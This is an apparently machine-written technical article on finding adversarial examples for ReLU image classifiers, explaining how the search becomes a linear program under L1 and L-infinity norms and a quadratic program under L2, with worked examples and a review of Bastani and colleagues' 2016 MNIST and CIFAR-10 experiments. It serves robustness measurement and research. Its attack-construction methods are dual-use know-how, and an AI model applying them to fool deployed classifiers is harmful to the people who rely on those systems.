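# Adversarial search under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms: linear programs, quadratic programs and what they cost

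## What is adversarial search, and what does a norm decide?

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong. In the standard case, someone changes an image's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that recognised the original puts the altered image in another class. Adversarial search is the task of finding such inputs, and usually of finding the closest one. Researchers use it to attack classifiers and also to measure their robustness, since the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example shows how much disturbance the classifier tolerates there. A norm measures the size of a change, so the choice of norm decides which change is smallest. It also decides what kind of optimisation problem the search becomes, and hence how much computation it takes.

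### Scores, perturbations and three norms

A classifier with K classes computes a score for each class, f₁(x) to f_K(x), from an input x and picks the class with the largest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. The softmax function usually turns them into probabilities but keeps their order, so a search for a changed decision can use the logits alone. An image with d pixel values is a vector in [0,1]^d, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length, and x + δ is the changed input.

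Three norms measure the size of δ:

- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary Euclidean length.
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖_∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single absolute change.

For δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) the L1 norm is 0.6, the L2 norm is √0.14 ≈ 0.374, and the L-infinity norm is 0.3.

The unit ball of a norm is the set of all vectors of norm at most 1. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. In higher dimensions, people still call these shapes a diamond, a sphere and a box. The diamond and the box have flat faces, so finitely many linear inequalities describe them exactly, while the sphere is curved and would need infinitely many.

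The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is smaller. For example, if one perturbation changes a single pixel by 0.3 and another changes nine pixels by 0.1 each, the first is smaller under L1 (0.3 against 0.9) and the second is smaller under L-infinity (0.1 against 0.3). Under L2, both have size 0.3.

L-infinity became the common choice for images early on, and much of the case for it comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that, and the L-infinity norm bounds every entry. The effect of a perturbation can also grow with the number of pixels while its L-infinity norm stays the same. If a linear score has n weights of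 average absolute size m, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. With 784 pixels, weights of average absolute size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.784. The best perturbation of this kind also takes little computation, since it is ε times the sign of the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step of an 8-bit image, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the class that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph. By 2016, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues) called the L-infinity bound an established condition.

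The first work on adversarial examples, by Szegedy and colleagues, minimised the L2 norm, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). L2 limits the total energy of a change but lets single pixels move further than their neighbours. L1 suits an attacker who wants to change few pixels. Counting the changed entries directly gives a badly behaved optimisation problem, and MOSEK's *Modeling Cookbook* (2025) describes L1 as the overwhelmingly popular convex substitute for that count. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the norms is a faithful model of human sight, and they decline to rank them.

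### Two ways to pose the search

Suppose the classifier assigns class c to x. The minimum-norm form asks for the smallest perturbation that changes this decision:

minimise ‖δ‖
subject to f_l(x + δ) ≥ f_c(x + δ) for at least one class l ≠ c,
and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

This version is from Croce and Hein (2018), *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. The sign "≥" allows a tie between two classes. With a strict inequality, there would generally be no smallest perturbation, only perturbations that get closer and closer to the tie. The last line ensures that the result is a valid image.

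The fixed-budget form sets a limit ε in advance and looks for the most harmful perturbation within it:

minimise f_c(x + δ) − max over l ≠ c of f_l(x + δ)
subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,
and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

The quantity on the first line is the margin by which class c leads, and it falls below zero once another class overtakes c. *Square Attack* (2019), which writes y for the correct class, minimises this margin without using gradients. Other attacks use a different loss. The norm is in the constraints of the fixed-budget form and in the objective of the minimum-norm form. For L2, the type of program depends on which form is used.

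Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), who compared more than a hundred attack implementations in *AttackBench*, regard the minimum-norm form as harder for gradient methods than the fixed-budget form. Its misclassification constraint has no useful derivative, and the attack must both find a perturbation that works and keep it small. The minimum-norm form also gives more information. Bastani and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at a point as the smallest ε at which the label can change. Knowing this value for every test input lets us compute the robust accuracy at any budget by counting, whereas a fixed-budget run gives it for only one budget.

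Bisection solves the second form by solving the first repeatedly. A perturbation that fits a budget of 0.1 also fits a budget of 0.2, so there is a threshold below which no perturbation changes the decision and above which some perturbation does. Bisection starts with an interval that contains the threshold and solves the fixed-budget problem at its midpoint. It keeps the lower half if the decision changes and the upper half if it does not, then repeats. *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, shows that shrinking an interval of length u − l to a tolerance τ takes exactly ⌈log₂((u − l)/τ)⌉ rounds. No pixel can move by more than 1, so under L-infinity the interval [0, 1] contains the threshold whenever an adversarial example exists, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten solves. For a 784-pixel image the L1 norm can reach 784, and the same tolerance takes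 twenty.

In practice, the search starts from a single value of ε rather than the whole interval. Cinà and colleagues start at ε = 1/255 for L-infinity, 1 for L2 and 10 for L1. They double ε when the attack fails and halve it when the attack succeeds until they have bracketed the threshold, then bisect, using ten search steps in all.

The accuracy of this procedure depends on its solver. A gradient attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so bisection with an attack gives an upper bound on the threshold. A relaxation replaces the network with an easier problem that allows more points. It can prove an input safe at ε, but its failure to do so proves nothing, so bisection with a relaxation gives a lower bound. Only an exact solver makes the two bounds meet. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses an attack for the upper bound and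 linear programs for the lower bound. Its tightest linear programs took so much computation that the experiment covered only ten samples from the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Five kinds of program

An optimisation problem with a standard form is called a program, and solvers are built for particular forms. Two variables, u and v, are enough to show the five forms that matter here.

| Class | Example | Optimum |
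|---|---|---|
| Linear program (LP) | minimise u + v subject to 3u + v ≥ 2, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 | (2/3, 0), value 2/3 |
| Quadratic program (QP) | minimise u² + v² under the same constraints | (0.6, 0.2), value 0.4 |
| Second-order cone program (SOCP) | maximise 3u + v subject to √(u² + v²) ≤ 1 | about (0.95, 0.32), value √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Mixed-integer linear program (MILP) | the LP above, with u either 0 or 1 | (1, 0), value 1 |
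| Mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP) | the QP above, with u either 0 or 1 | (1, 0), value 1 |

The LP and the QP have the same constraints and differ only in the objective. The LP has its optimum at a corner of the allowed set. Any LP with a finite optimum has an optimum at a corner, provided the allowed set has one. The QP has its optimum partway along an edge, where a circle growing from the origin first touches the line 3u + v = 2. The QP minimises the squared length because the length itself involves a square root and is not quadratic. Squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so the same point minimises both.

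An SOCP keeps a linear objective but allows an L2 norm in its constraints. The QP and the SOCP in the table are small examples of the two forms of the search. The QP's solution is the shortest vector with 3u + v ≥ 2, which has length √0.4 ≈ 0.632. If we reduce the SOCP's radius from 1 to this length, the largest value of 3u + v is 2.

Whole-number variables make a program hard in general. If u may take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP relaxes to the LP, whose value of 2/3 is a lower bound on the true answer of 1. Solvers for mixed-integer programs rely heavily on such bounds.

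### ReLU networks and their linear regions

The scores of a ReLU network, the most common type of neural network, are piecewise linear functions of its input rather than linear ones. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes max(0, t). It is on when it passes a positive number through unchanged and off when it replaces a negative number with zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of ReLUs and ends in a weighted sum that gives the scores.

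Suppose we fix whether each ReLU in the network is on or off. The first layer computes W₁z + b₁ from an input z, the ReLUs multiply each entry by 1 if on or 0 if off, the second layer applies another weighted sum, and so on. Every step is affine (linear plus a constant), so their composition is too. The scores therefore take the form f(z) = Vz + a, where the matrix V and vector a depend only on the on/off pattern.

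This formula holds for the inputs that produce the pattern. The number entering a first-layer unit is an affine function of z, and the unit is on when that number is positive, so fixing the unit as on or off imposes one linear inequality on z. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the number entering a second-layer unit is also affine in z, and the same argument applies to each later layer. A network with N hidden units therefore gives N linear inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope, the linear region of that pattern. Many of the inequalities may be redundant. Bastani and colleagues draw the region around one training point of a network with eight hidden units, and six of the eight inequalities are redundant there. The pixel limits 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 are also linear, so adding them still leaves a polytope. Croce and Hein work out the matrices for fully connected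 networks and note that convolutional and residual networks, max-pooling and average-pooling also give piecewise affine scores.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to write out in full. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and let the scores be f_A = 1 − h₁ − h₂ and f_B = h₁ + h₂. Class B wins or ties where h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5. The lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ cut the square [0,1]² into four triangles that meet at its centre.

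| Units on | Region | f_B on the region | Where B wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ x₂ (right) | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≥ 0.75 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ (top) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ x₂ (bottom) | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ (left) | 0 | nowhere |

The boundary between the classes is a bent line with one straight piece in each of three regions. The left region contains no piece of it, so for an input there, a search confined to that region finds no adversarial example. Two hidden units allow at most four activation patterns, and N units allow up to 2^N. Many patterns never occur, but Croce and Hein point out that the number of regions still grows exponentially with the size of the network. A search can visit regions one at a time, or it can give ReLUs 0/1 variables and use a mixed-integer solver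 on the whole network, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does.

The input x = (0.4, 0.2) lies in the bottom region, and the network assigns it to class A with scores 0.8 and 0.2. To reach class B in that region, the difference x₁ − x₂ must rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Under L-infinity, the smallest perturbation that does this raises x₁ by 0.15 and lowers x₂ by 0.15, for a norm of 0.15. The same perturbation is also the smallest under L2, with a norm of about 0.212. Under L1 the minimum norm is 0.3, which both (0.3, 0) and (0.15, −0.15) achieve. The perturbation (0, −0.3) has the same L1 norm, but the pixel limits rule it out because it would push x₂ below zero. No other region contains a closer class B point in any of the three norms. With a budget of ε = 0.2, an attacker can therefore change this decision under L-infinity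 but not under L1 or L2.

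## How does the search become a linear program under L-infinity?

In 2016, Bastani and colleagues reduced the search for the closest adversarial example to a linear program. They wrote exact constraints for a whole ReLU network. Because these are too hard to solve in general, they searched only the linear region containing the original input. Inside that region the scores are affine, and under L-infinity the rest of the problem is linear too.

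### Exact constraints with "or" conditions

Let x be the original input, which the network puts in class c, and let z = x + δ be the changed input. An attacker picks a target class l ≠ c and looks for the closest z that the network assigns to l. For each hidden unit j, let t_j be the number that enters its ReLU and h_j the number that leaves it. Bastani and colleagues treat all these numbers as unknowns, together with z and the scores f₁ to f_K, and impose four kinds of condition:

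- Weighted sums: each t_j and each score equals a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.
- ReLUs: either t_j ≤ 0 and h_j = 0, or t_j ≥ 0 and h_j = t_j.
- Target class: f_l ≥ f_k for every other class k.
- Distance: |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

Once z is fixed, the weighted sums and ReLUs force every other unknown to take the value the network computes. The conditions therefore have a solution exactly when some z within ε of x belongs to class l, counting ties. The smallest such ε is the distance to class l, and the minimum over all l ≠ c is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Convolutional layers are also weighted sums, and max-pooling leads to "or" conditions much like those of a ReLU.

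A linear program can't directly express the "or" in the ReLU condition because its allowed set must be convex, which means that if it contains two points, it contains the whole line segment between them. The pairs (t, h) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the ReLU condition, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, since a ReLU turns 0 into 0. We could choose one side of each "or", solve the resulting problem, and repeat this for every combination, but N hidden units allow up to 2^N combinations.

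### Keeping the branch that the input takes

Bastani and colleagues solve the problem for one combination only. They run the network on x, note which side of each "or" holds there, and discard the other side:

- if unit j is off at x, require t_j ≤ 0 and h_j = 0;
- if unit j is on at x, require t_j ≥ 0 and h_j = t_j.

The displayed formula in the paper by Bastani and colleagues has the two outputs swapped, so that an off unit passes its input through and an on unit outputs 0. This is a misprint, since combining the formula with the original ReLU conditions would allow only inputs for which every unit receives exactly 0. The accompanying text gives the rule correctly. A reviewer remarked that the conditions looked switched, but the published version still has the error.

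This step is called a convex restriction. It is the opposite of a relaxation because it removes points instead of adding them. Every remaining z is an actual input with its true scores, and the set of all such z is the linear region of x.

### The program

The distance condition still contains absolute values. Two inequalities per coordinate replace them, and ε becomes a variable:

minimise ε
subject to z_i − x_i ≤ ε and x_i − z_i ≤ ε for every coordinate i,
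the weighted sums,
the chosen branch of every ReLU,
and f_l ≥ f_k for every class k ≠ l.

The inequalities force ε to be at least as large as every change, and minimising ε brings it down to the largest one, which is the L-infinity norm of δ. Because ε is a variable, a single solve finds the minimum distance without bisection. The pixel limits add two more linear inequalities per coordinate. Only the objective and the first line of constraints depend on the norm, so a version for L1 or L2 would keep the rest.

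Substituting the affine formula for the scores removes the hidden-layer variables. That leaves d + 1 variables and 2d + N + K − 1 inequalities, not counting the pixel limits. A 28 × 28 image and ten classes give 785 variables and 1,577 inequalities, plus one more inequality for each hidden unit.

The two-input network with hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) gives a program small enough to solve by hand. At x = (0.4, 0.2) only h₂ is on, so with class B as the target the program is:

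minimise ε
subject to z₁ − 0.4 ≤ ε and 0.4 − z₁ ≤ ε,
z₂ − 0.2 ≤ ε and 0.2 − z₂ ≤ ε,
z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 (h₁ stays off),
z₁ ≥ z₂ (h₂ stays on),
and z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.5 (class B wins or ties).

Adding z₁ − 0.4 ≤ ε to 0.2 − z₂ ≤ ε gives z₁ − z₂ ≤ 0.2 + 2ε. The left side must be at least 0.5, so ε ≥ 0.15. The point z = (0.55, 0.05) satisfies every constraint with ε = 0.15, so it is optimal.

### Adding constraints only when the solution breaks them

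In this example, the optimum stays at (0.55, 0.05) if we delete the two inequalities that keep z inside the region. Most inequalities in larger networks don't affect the optimum either, and Bastani and colleagues use this to save time. They first solve the program with only the equations. If the solution violates any of the missing inequalities, they add the violated ones and solve again, until the solution violates none.

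This lazy procedure gives the same optimum as the full program. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so a solution of the smaller program that satisfies all the constraints is also optimal for the full one. The procedure must end, because in the worst case it adds every inequality. Bastani and colleagues describe the gain as an order of magnitude. However, their search on a network for handwritten digits took about 1.5 seconds per input with lazy constraints and over two minutes without them, which suggests a speedup of at least 80 times.

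### Why the answer is an upper bound

The linear program finds the closest adversarial example in one region, but another region may contain a closer one. For example, suppose a network has a single input x between 0 and 1, hidden units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 0.45 − x), and scores f_A = 0.9 and f_B = h₁ + 10h₂. At x = 0.5, the network chooses class A because f_A = 0.9 and f_B = 0.5. Unit h₂ is off in this region, so f_B = x and the scores are equal only at x = 0.9. The linear program therefore returns a distance of 0.4. But if x decreases instead, h₂ turns on below 0.45 and the scores are equal at x = 0.4, so the true distance is 0.1.

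The program has no solution when the input's region contains no adversarial example, as in the left region of the two-input network. The input x = (0.4, 0.5) lies in that region, and the classes tie at (0.7, 0.2), only 0.3 away. By the formal definition, the estimated distance is still infinite, so x counts as robust at every budget.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives a test for when one region is enough. The test uses the L-infinity distance from x to a hyperplane w·z + b = 0, which is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁ because L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity. Let d_B be the distance from x to the nearest boundary of its region, and d_D the distance to the nearest hyperplane on which another class ties with c under the region's affine formula. If d_D ≤ d_B, the input reaches the decision boundary before it can leave the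 region, so d_D is the true minimum. If d_B is smaller, d_B is only a lower bound on the minimum. For x = (0.4, 0.2) in the two-input network, d_B = 0.1 and d_D = 0.15, so the test guarantees that no perturbation below 0.1 works, and the program finds one of size 0.15 that does.

How often one region is enough depends on the network. Croce and colleagues report that normally trained networks have regions too small for their test to give useful guarantees. When they trained networks to have larger regions, the test gave the exact minimum for up to 99% of test points, depending on the dataset. However, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows pairs of traffic-sign images that look quite different but lie in the same region. Croce and Hein found that the input's own region sometimes contains the closest adversarial example,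 but they treat that region as the first of many to search.

Bastani and colleagues kept the search in the first linear region because they expected adversarial examples to be most likely where the network is exactly linear. They inferred this from the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. The inference is weak because a network can behave almost linearly across many regions, as one reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues objected. Another reviewer noted that nothing guarantees the smallest perturbation lies in the search space.

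The choice of target class can raise the estimate further. An exact search within the region would solve one program for each class other than c, nine for ten classes, and keep the smallest distance. Bastani and colleagues solve only one, targeting the class with the second-highest score at x, which may not be the closest. Suppose that class scores 2 points below c, and its weights differ from those of c by a vector of L1 norm 10. The hyperplane where the two scores tie is then 0.2 away from x. If a third class scores 3 points below c but its weight difference has norm 30, its hyperplane is only 0.1 away.

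### Adversarial frequency and severity

To describe a whole network, Bastani and colleagues turn the distances for individual inputs into two statistics. Both depend on a threshold ε:

- Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose nearest adversarial example is at distance ε or less.
- Adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among those inputs. A smaller number is worse.

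Since the program never underestimates a distance, it never overestimates the frequency. Severity has no such guarantee, because an overestimated distance may raise the average or may pass the threshold and be left out of it. Severity can also get worse when a network improves. If two inputs have distances 5 and 15 and the threshold is 20, the severity is 10. If a defence moves the second distance to 25, only the first is counted and the severity falls to 5, even though neither input has become easier to attack. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues raised a similar objection. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a short account of the same work, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues kept the frequency and dropped the severity. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still lists both, and treats frequency as the more important.

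### The 2016 experiment on handwritten digits

The main experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with ReLUs in place of its original sigmoid units, to classify MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The threshold was 20 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.078 on a 0–1 scale. The baseline was the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and the classification loss for the target class. Both methods targeted the runner-up class and took about 1.5 seconds per input.

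The linear program gave an adversarial frequency of 7.15%, compared with 1.32% for the baseline. Both figures are lower bounds on the true frequency, because each counts only inputs for which the method found an adversarial example, so the higher figure is the better estimate. A single step of size 20 along the sign of the gradient did far worse than either method, succeeding on one of 10,000 test images.

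MNIST stores pixel brightness as integers, and rounding a solution of the linear program often restored the original class. Bastani and colleagues therefore required the target class to lead by a margin of 3.0 when generating training examples. For the baseline they used a margin of 0.15, because it found significantly fewer examples with a larger one. A larger margin pushes solutions further from x, so this difference could only have worsened the linear program's results in the comparison.

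### Which norm did the baseline minimise?

Bastani and colleagues describe the baseline as minimising the L-infinity norm plus the loss. The original paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), points to L2, as does Carlini and Wagner's account of it. In that paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues state the problem as minimising ‖r‖₂, where r is the perturbation. They don't name a norm for the size of r in the version they solve, but they report distortions as a root mean square, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The L-infinity description appears again in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023).

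In their experiment, Bastani and colleagues used a baseline that very probably minimised the L2 norm. It was Tabacof and Valle's tool from *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). Tabacof and Valle don't name the norm either, but they describe their formulation as essentially the same as that of Szegedy and colleagues. Their measurements also fit L2 better than L-infinity. An L-infinity minimiser tends to change many pixels by the same maximum amount, whereas on a convolutional MNIST network the tool's perturbations had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, with a few pixels changing far more than the rest. This evidence is indirect, because a perturbation that changed only a few pixels, all by the same amount, would also have heavy tails.

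If so, the scoring put it at a disadvantage. Suppose class l overtakes class c once w·δ reaches m, where w has one entry of 5 and a hundred entries of 1. The smallest perturbation in L2 is proportional to w, and its largest entry is 5m/125 = 0.04m. The smallest in L-infinity changes every pixel by m/105, or about 0.0095m. With m = 1,000 on the 0–255 scale, the L2 solution changes one pixel by 40, while the L-infinity solution changes every pixel by about 9.5. At a threshold of 20, this input would count as robust under an L2 attack, even one that finds the exact L2 minimum.

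Part of the gap between 1.32% and 7.15% may therefore come from the objective rather than from a weakness in L-BFGS. The experiment cannot separate these two causes because it did not run both methods in the same norm. The paper by Bastani and colleagues also did not check that the baseline reproduced the original attack's results, and a reviewer complained about this. The result supports the linear program as a better measure of L-infinity robustness than this baseline, but does not show that the linear program is a better optimiser.

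### Training on the examples found

Bastani and colleagues also used the examples to make the network more robust. They attacked every training image, added the results to the training set and continued training at a lower learning rate. They ran this fine-tuning for one or two rounds with each method, then measured every network with both methods. Severities in the table are in steps of brightness, not numbers of changed pixels.

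| Network | Accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, LP | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| LP examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| LP examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

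Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to one attack algorithm, and warn against testing a defence with the same attack that produced its training data. The warning is sound, but if the L-BFGS baseline minimised L2, the network may have overfitted to the norm as much as to the algorithm.

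The warning also applies to their own method, because the fall from 7.15% to 5.03% was measured with the same linear program used for training. The L-BFGS column provides an independent check. There, two rounds of training on LP examples reduced the frequency from 1.32% to 1.12%, a drop of about 15%. The LP severity fell from 12.4 to 11.7, but this doesn't necessarily mean that any input became less robust, because distances that rise above the threshold are no longer included in the average.

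### A larger network

The second test used a 23-layer network-in-network model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each input took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The network classified 91.31% of test images correctly, but the linear program found an adversarial frequency of 61.5% at the same threshold of 20, with a severity of only 2.82. In one case, changing values by at most 3 steps out of 255 switched the network's label from automobile to truck. Bastani and colleagues reported no L-BFGS figures for this network.

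One round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, but accuracy fell to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues concluded that a significant improvement would need new techniques. Because the program searched only one region and one target class for each image, 59.6% was a lower bound on the share of images an attacker could have changed within the budget.

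## What changes in the program when the norm is L1 or L2?

To switch the linear program of Bastani and colleagues to L1 or L2, we replace the objective and the inequalities that bound the change to each pixel by ε. The constraints for the region, the target class and the pixel limits describe the network and the image, so they stay the same in every norm.

### The three programs side by side

For an input with d pixels, a network with N hidden units and a target class l, the programs are:

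| | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise | ε | t₁ + … + t_d | δ₁² + … + δ_d² |
| Norm constraints | −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i | −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i | none |
| Region | N inequalities on x + δ | the same | the same |
| Target class | f_l ≥ f_k at x + δ for every k ≠ l | the same | the same |
| Pixel limits | 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i | the same | the same |
| Variables besides δ | 1 | d | 0 |
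| Inequalities for the norm | 2d | 2d | 0 |
| Type | LP | LP | convex QP |

The L1 program replaces the common bound ε with a separate bound tᵢ for each coordinate. For a fixed δ, the smallest bound that satisfies both inequalities is tᵢ = |δᵢ|, as noted in UCLA's *Lecture 2 Piecewise-linear optimization*, so at the optimum the sum of the bounds equals ‖δ‖₁. The extra inequalities never rule out a perturbation, because each tᵢ can be as large as necessary. All three programs therefore search the same set of perturbations and differ only in the norm used to compare them.

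For a 28 × 28 image and ten classes, the L1 program has 1,568 variables, about twice as many as the L-infinity program, but both programs have the same number of inequalities. The L2 program has only 784 variables and, leaving out the pixel limits, 9 inequalities plus one for each hidden unit, but its objective is quadratic. A smaller program is not necessarily faster to solve.

Croce and Hein state the general rule that, within one linear region and for one target class, the search is a convex QP under L2 and an LP under L1 or L-infinity. Adding constraints that form a polytope doesn't change the problem type. Tjeng and colleagues use the same three norms in a mixed-integer program for a whole network. None of the norms adds an integer variable, but L2 turns the MILP into an MIQP, which needs a different solver. The general rule applies to the minimum-norm form of the search and fails for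 some other attack problems.

Modelling software does much of this rewriting automatically. UCLA's example in CVX, a MATLAB package, minimises an L1 norm while keeping every unknown between 0 and 1. The user enters the norm directly, and CVX builds the linear program.

An attacker who wants any change of decision, rather than a particular new class, can drop most of the class inequalities. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* gives the program for class l with the single inequality f_l ≥ f_c, where c is the original class, so a single hyperplane defines the class condition. A third class may score higher than both at the solution, but the decision has still changed. The smallest of the K − 1 distances, one for each other class, is still the distance to the nearest adversarial example in the region.

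### Why squaring is harmless, and how many solutions there are

Squaring the L2 norm keeps perturbations in the same order of size, so the minimiser stays the same. The distance is the square root of the solver's optimal value. The squared norm is convex whatever the network's weights are, because the weights appear only in the constraints.

The L2 program never has two solutions. Suppose that two different perturbations, δ and δ′, both had the minimum length r. The allowed set is convex, so it also contains their midpoint, whose squared length is

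‖(δ + δ′)/2‖₂² = r² − ‖δ − δ′‖₂²/4.

This is less than r², which contradicts the assumption that r was the minimum. The argument covers only one region and one target class, so two regions, or two classes, can still contain different adversarial examples at the same L2 distance.

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has either exactly one or infinitely many, according to lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London. The small two-input network has infinitely many L1 solutions at x = (0.4, 0.2), because a unit of change in either input has the same effect on the scores there. Every point on the segment from (0.3, 0) to (0.1, −0.2) has the minimum L1 norm of 0.3.

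L-infinity ties have a different cause. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so it doesn't penalise a useless change to another input that is no larger. If the condition is 2δ₁ ≥ 0.6 and the second input has zero weight, the minimum norm is 0.3, and δ₂ can take any value from −0.3 to 0.3.

The algorithm determines which of the tied solutions is returned. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and returns a corner. An interior-point method generally ends in the middle of the optimal set, unless a clean-up step then moves the answer to a corner. Two solvers can therefore return the same distance but quite different images. Under L2, they would also return the same image, up to numerical error.

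### The distance to one hyperplane

If neither the region's boundaries nor the pixel limits constrain the solution, only the class inequality remains. Let b = f_c(x) − f_l(x) be the lead of class c over the target class l, and let w be the vector of weights for how much each input raises f_l relative to f_c. The target class wins or ties when w·δ ≥ b. The smallest such δ always lies on the hyperplane w·δ = b, because any δ beyond the hyperplane can be scaled down until it reaches it, which reduces the norm.

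For L1, the distance follows from a chain of two inequalities:

w·δ ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |w_d||δ_d| ≤ ‖w‖_∞ ‖δ‖₁.

For L1, w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_∞‖δ‖₁. Since w·δ must equal b, ‖δ‖₁ is at least b/‖w‖_∞. A perturbation reaches this bound if it changes only the input with the largest absolute weight. For L-infinity, bounding each |δᵢ| by the largest one gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₁‖δ‖_∞. Equality requires every input with a nonzero weight to move by the full ‖δ‖_∞ in the direction of its weight's sign. For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w.

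In each case the distance is b divided by the dual norm of w. The last column of the table uses w = (2, 1) and b = 0.6, so the condition is 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.6.

| Norm of δ | Distance | Closest δ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | b/‖w‖₁ | δᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · b/‖w‖₁ | (0.2, 0.2), distance 0.2 |
| L1 | b/‖w‖_∞ | b/w_j at the largest weight w_j, zero elsewhere | (0.3, 0), distance 0.3 |
| L2 | b/‖w‖₂ | b · w/‖w‖₂² | (0.24, 0.12), distance about 0.268 |

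Each of the three points is the smallest only in its own norm. The L-infinity solution (0.2, 0.2) has an L1 norm of 0.4, a third more than necessary, and the L1 solution (0.3, 0) has an L-infinity norm of 0.3, 50% more than necessary.

Croce and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to derive the distance for every p-norm, including L1, L2 and L-infinity. A p-norm is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), and its dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula predates the study of adversarial examples. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) used a closed form for the closest point on a plane in any norm to find planes that separate two sets of points.

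*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a result by Melachrinoudis, also from 1997, that gives the closest point itself. In the closest δ, each |δᵢ| is proportional to |wᵢ|^(q−1), where q − 1 = 1/(p − 1). Under L2 the exponent is 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0, and the changes to all inputs with nonzero weights approach the same size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. At p = 1.1 it is 10, so an input with weight 2 changes 1,024 times as much as one with weight 1.

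The three distances can differ greatly in a high-dimensional problem. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, compare the norms of w when its direction is random and d is large. Their limits imply that with 784 inputs and an L2 distance of 1, the L-infinity distance is about 0.045 and the L1 distance about 7.7. If a classifier uses only one input, the distance is the same in all three norms. A budget of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

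### The same boundary can matter in one norm and not in another

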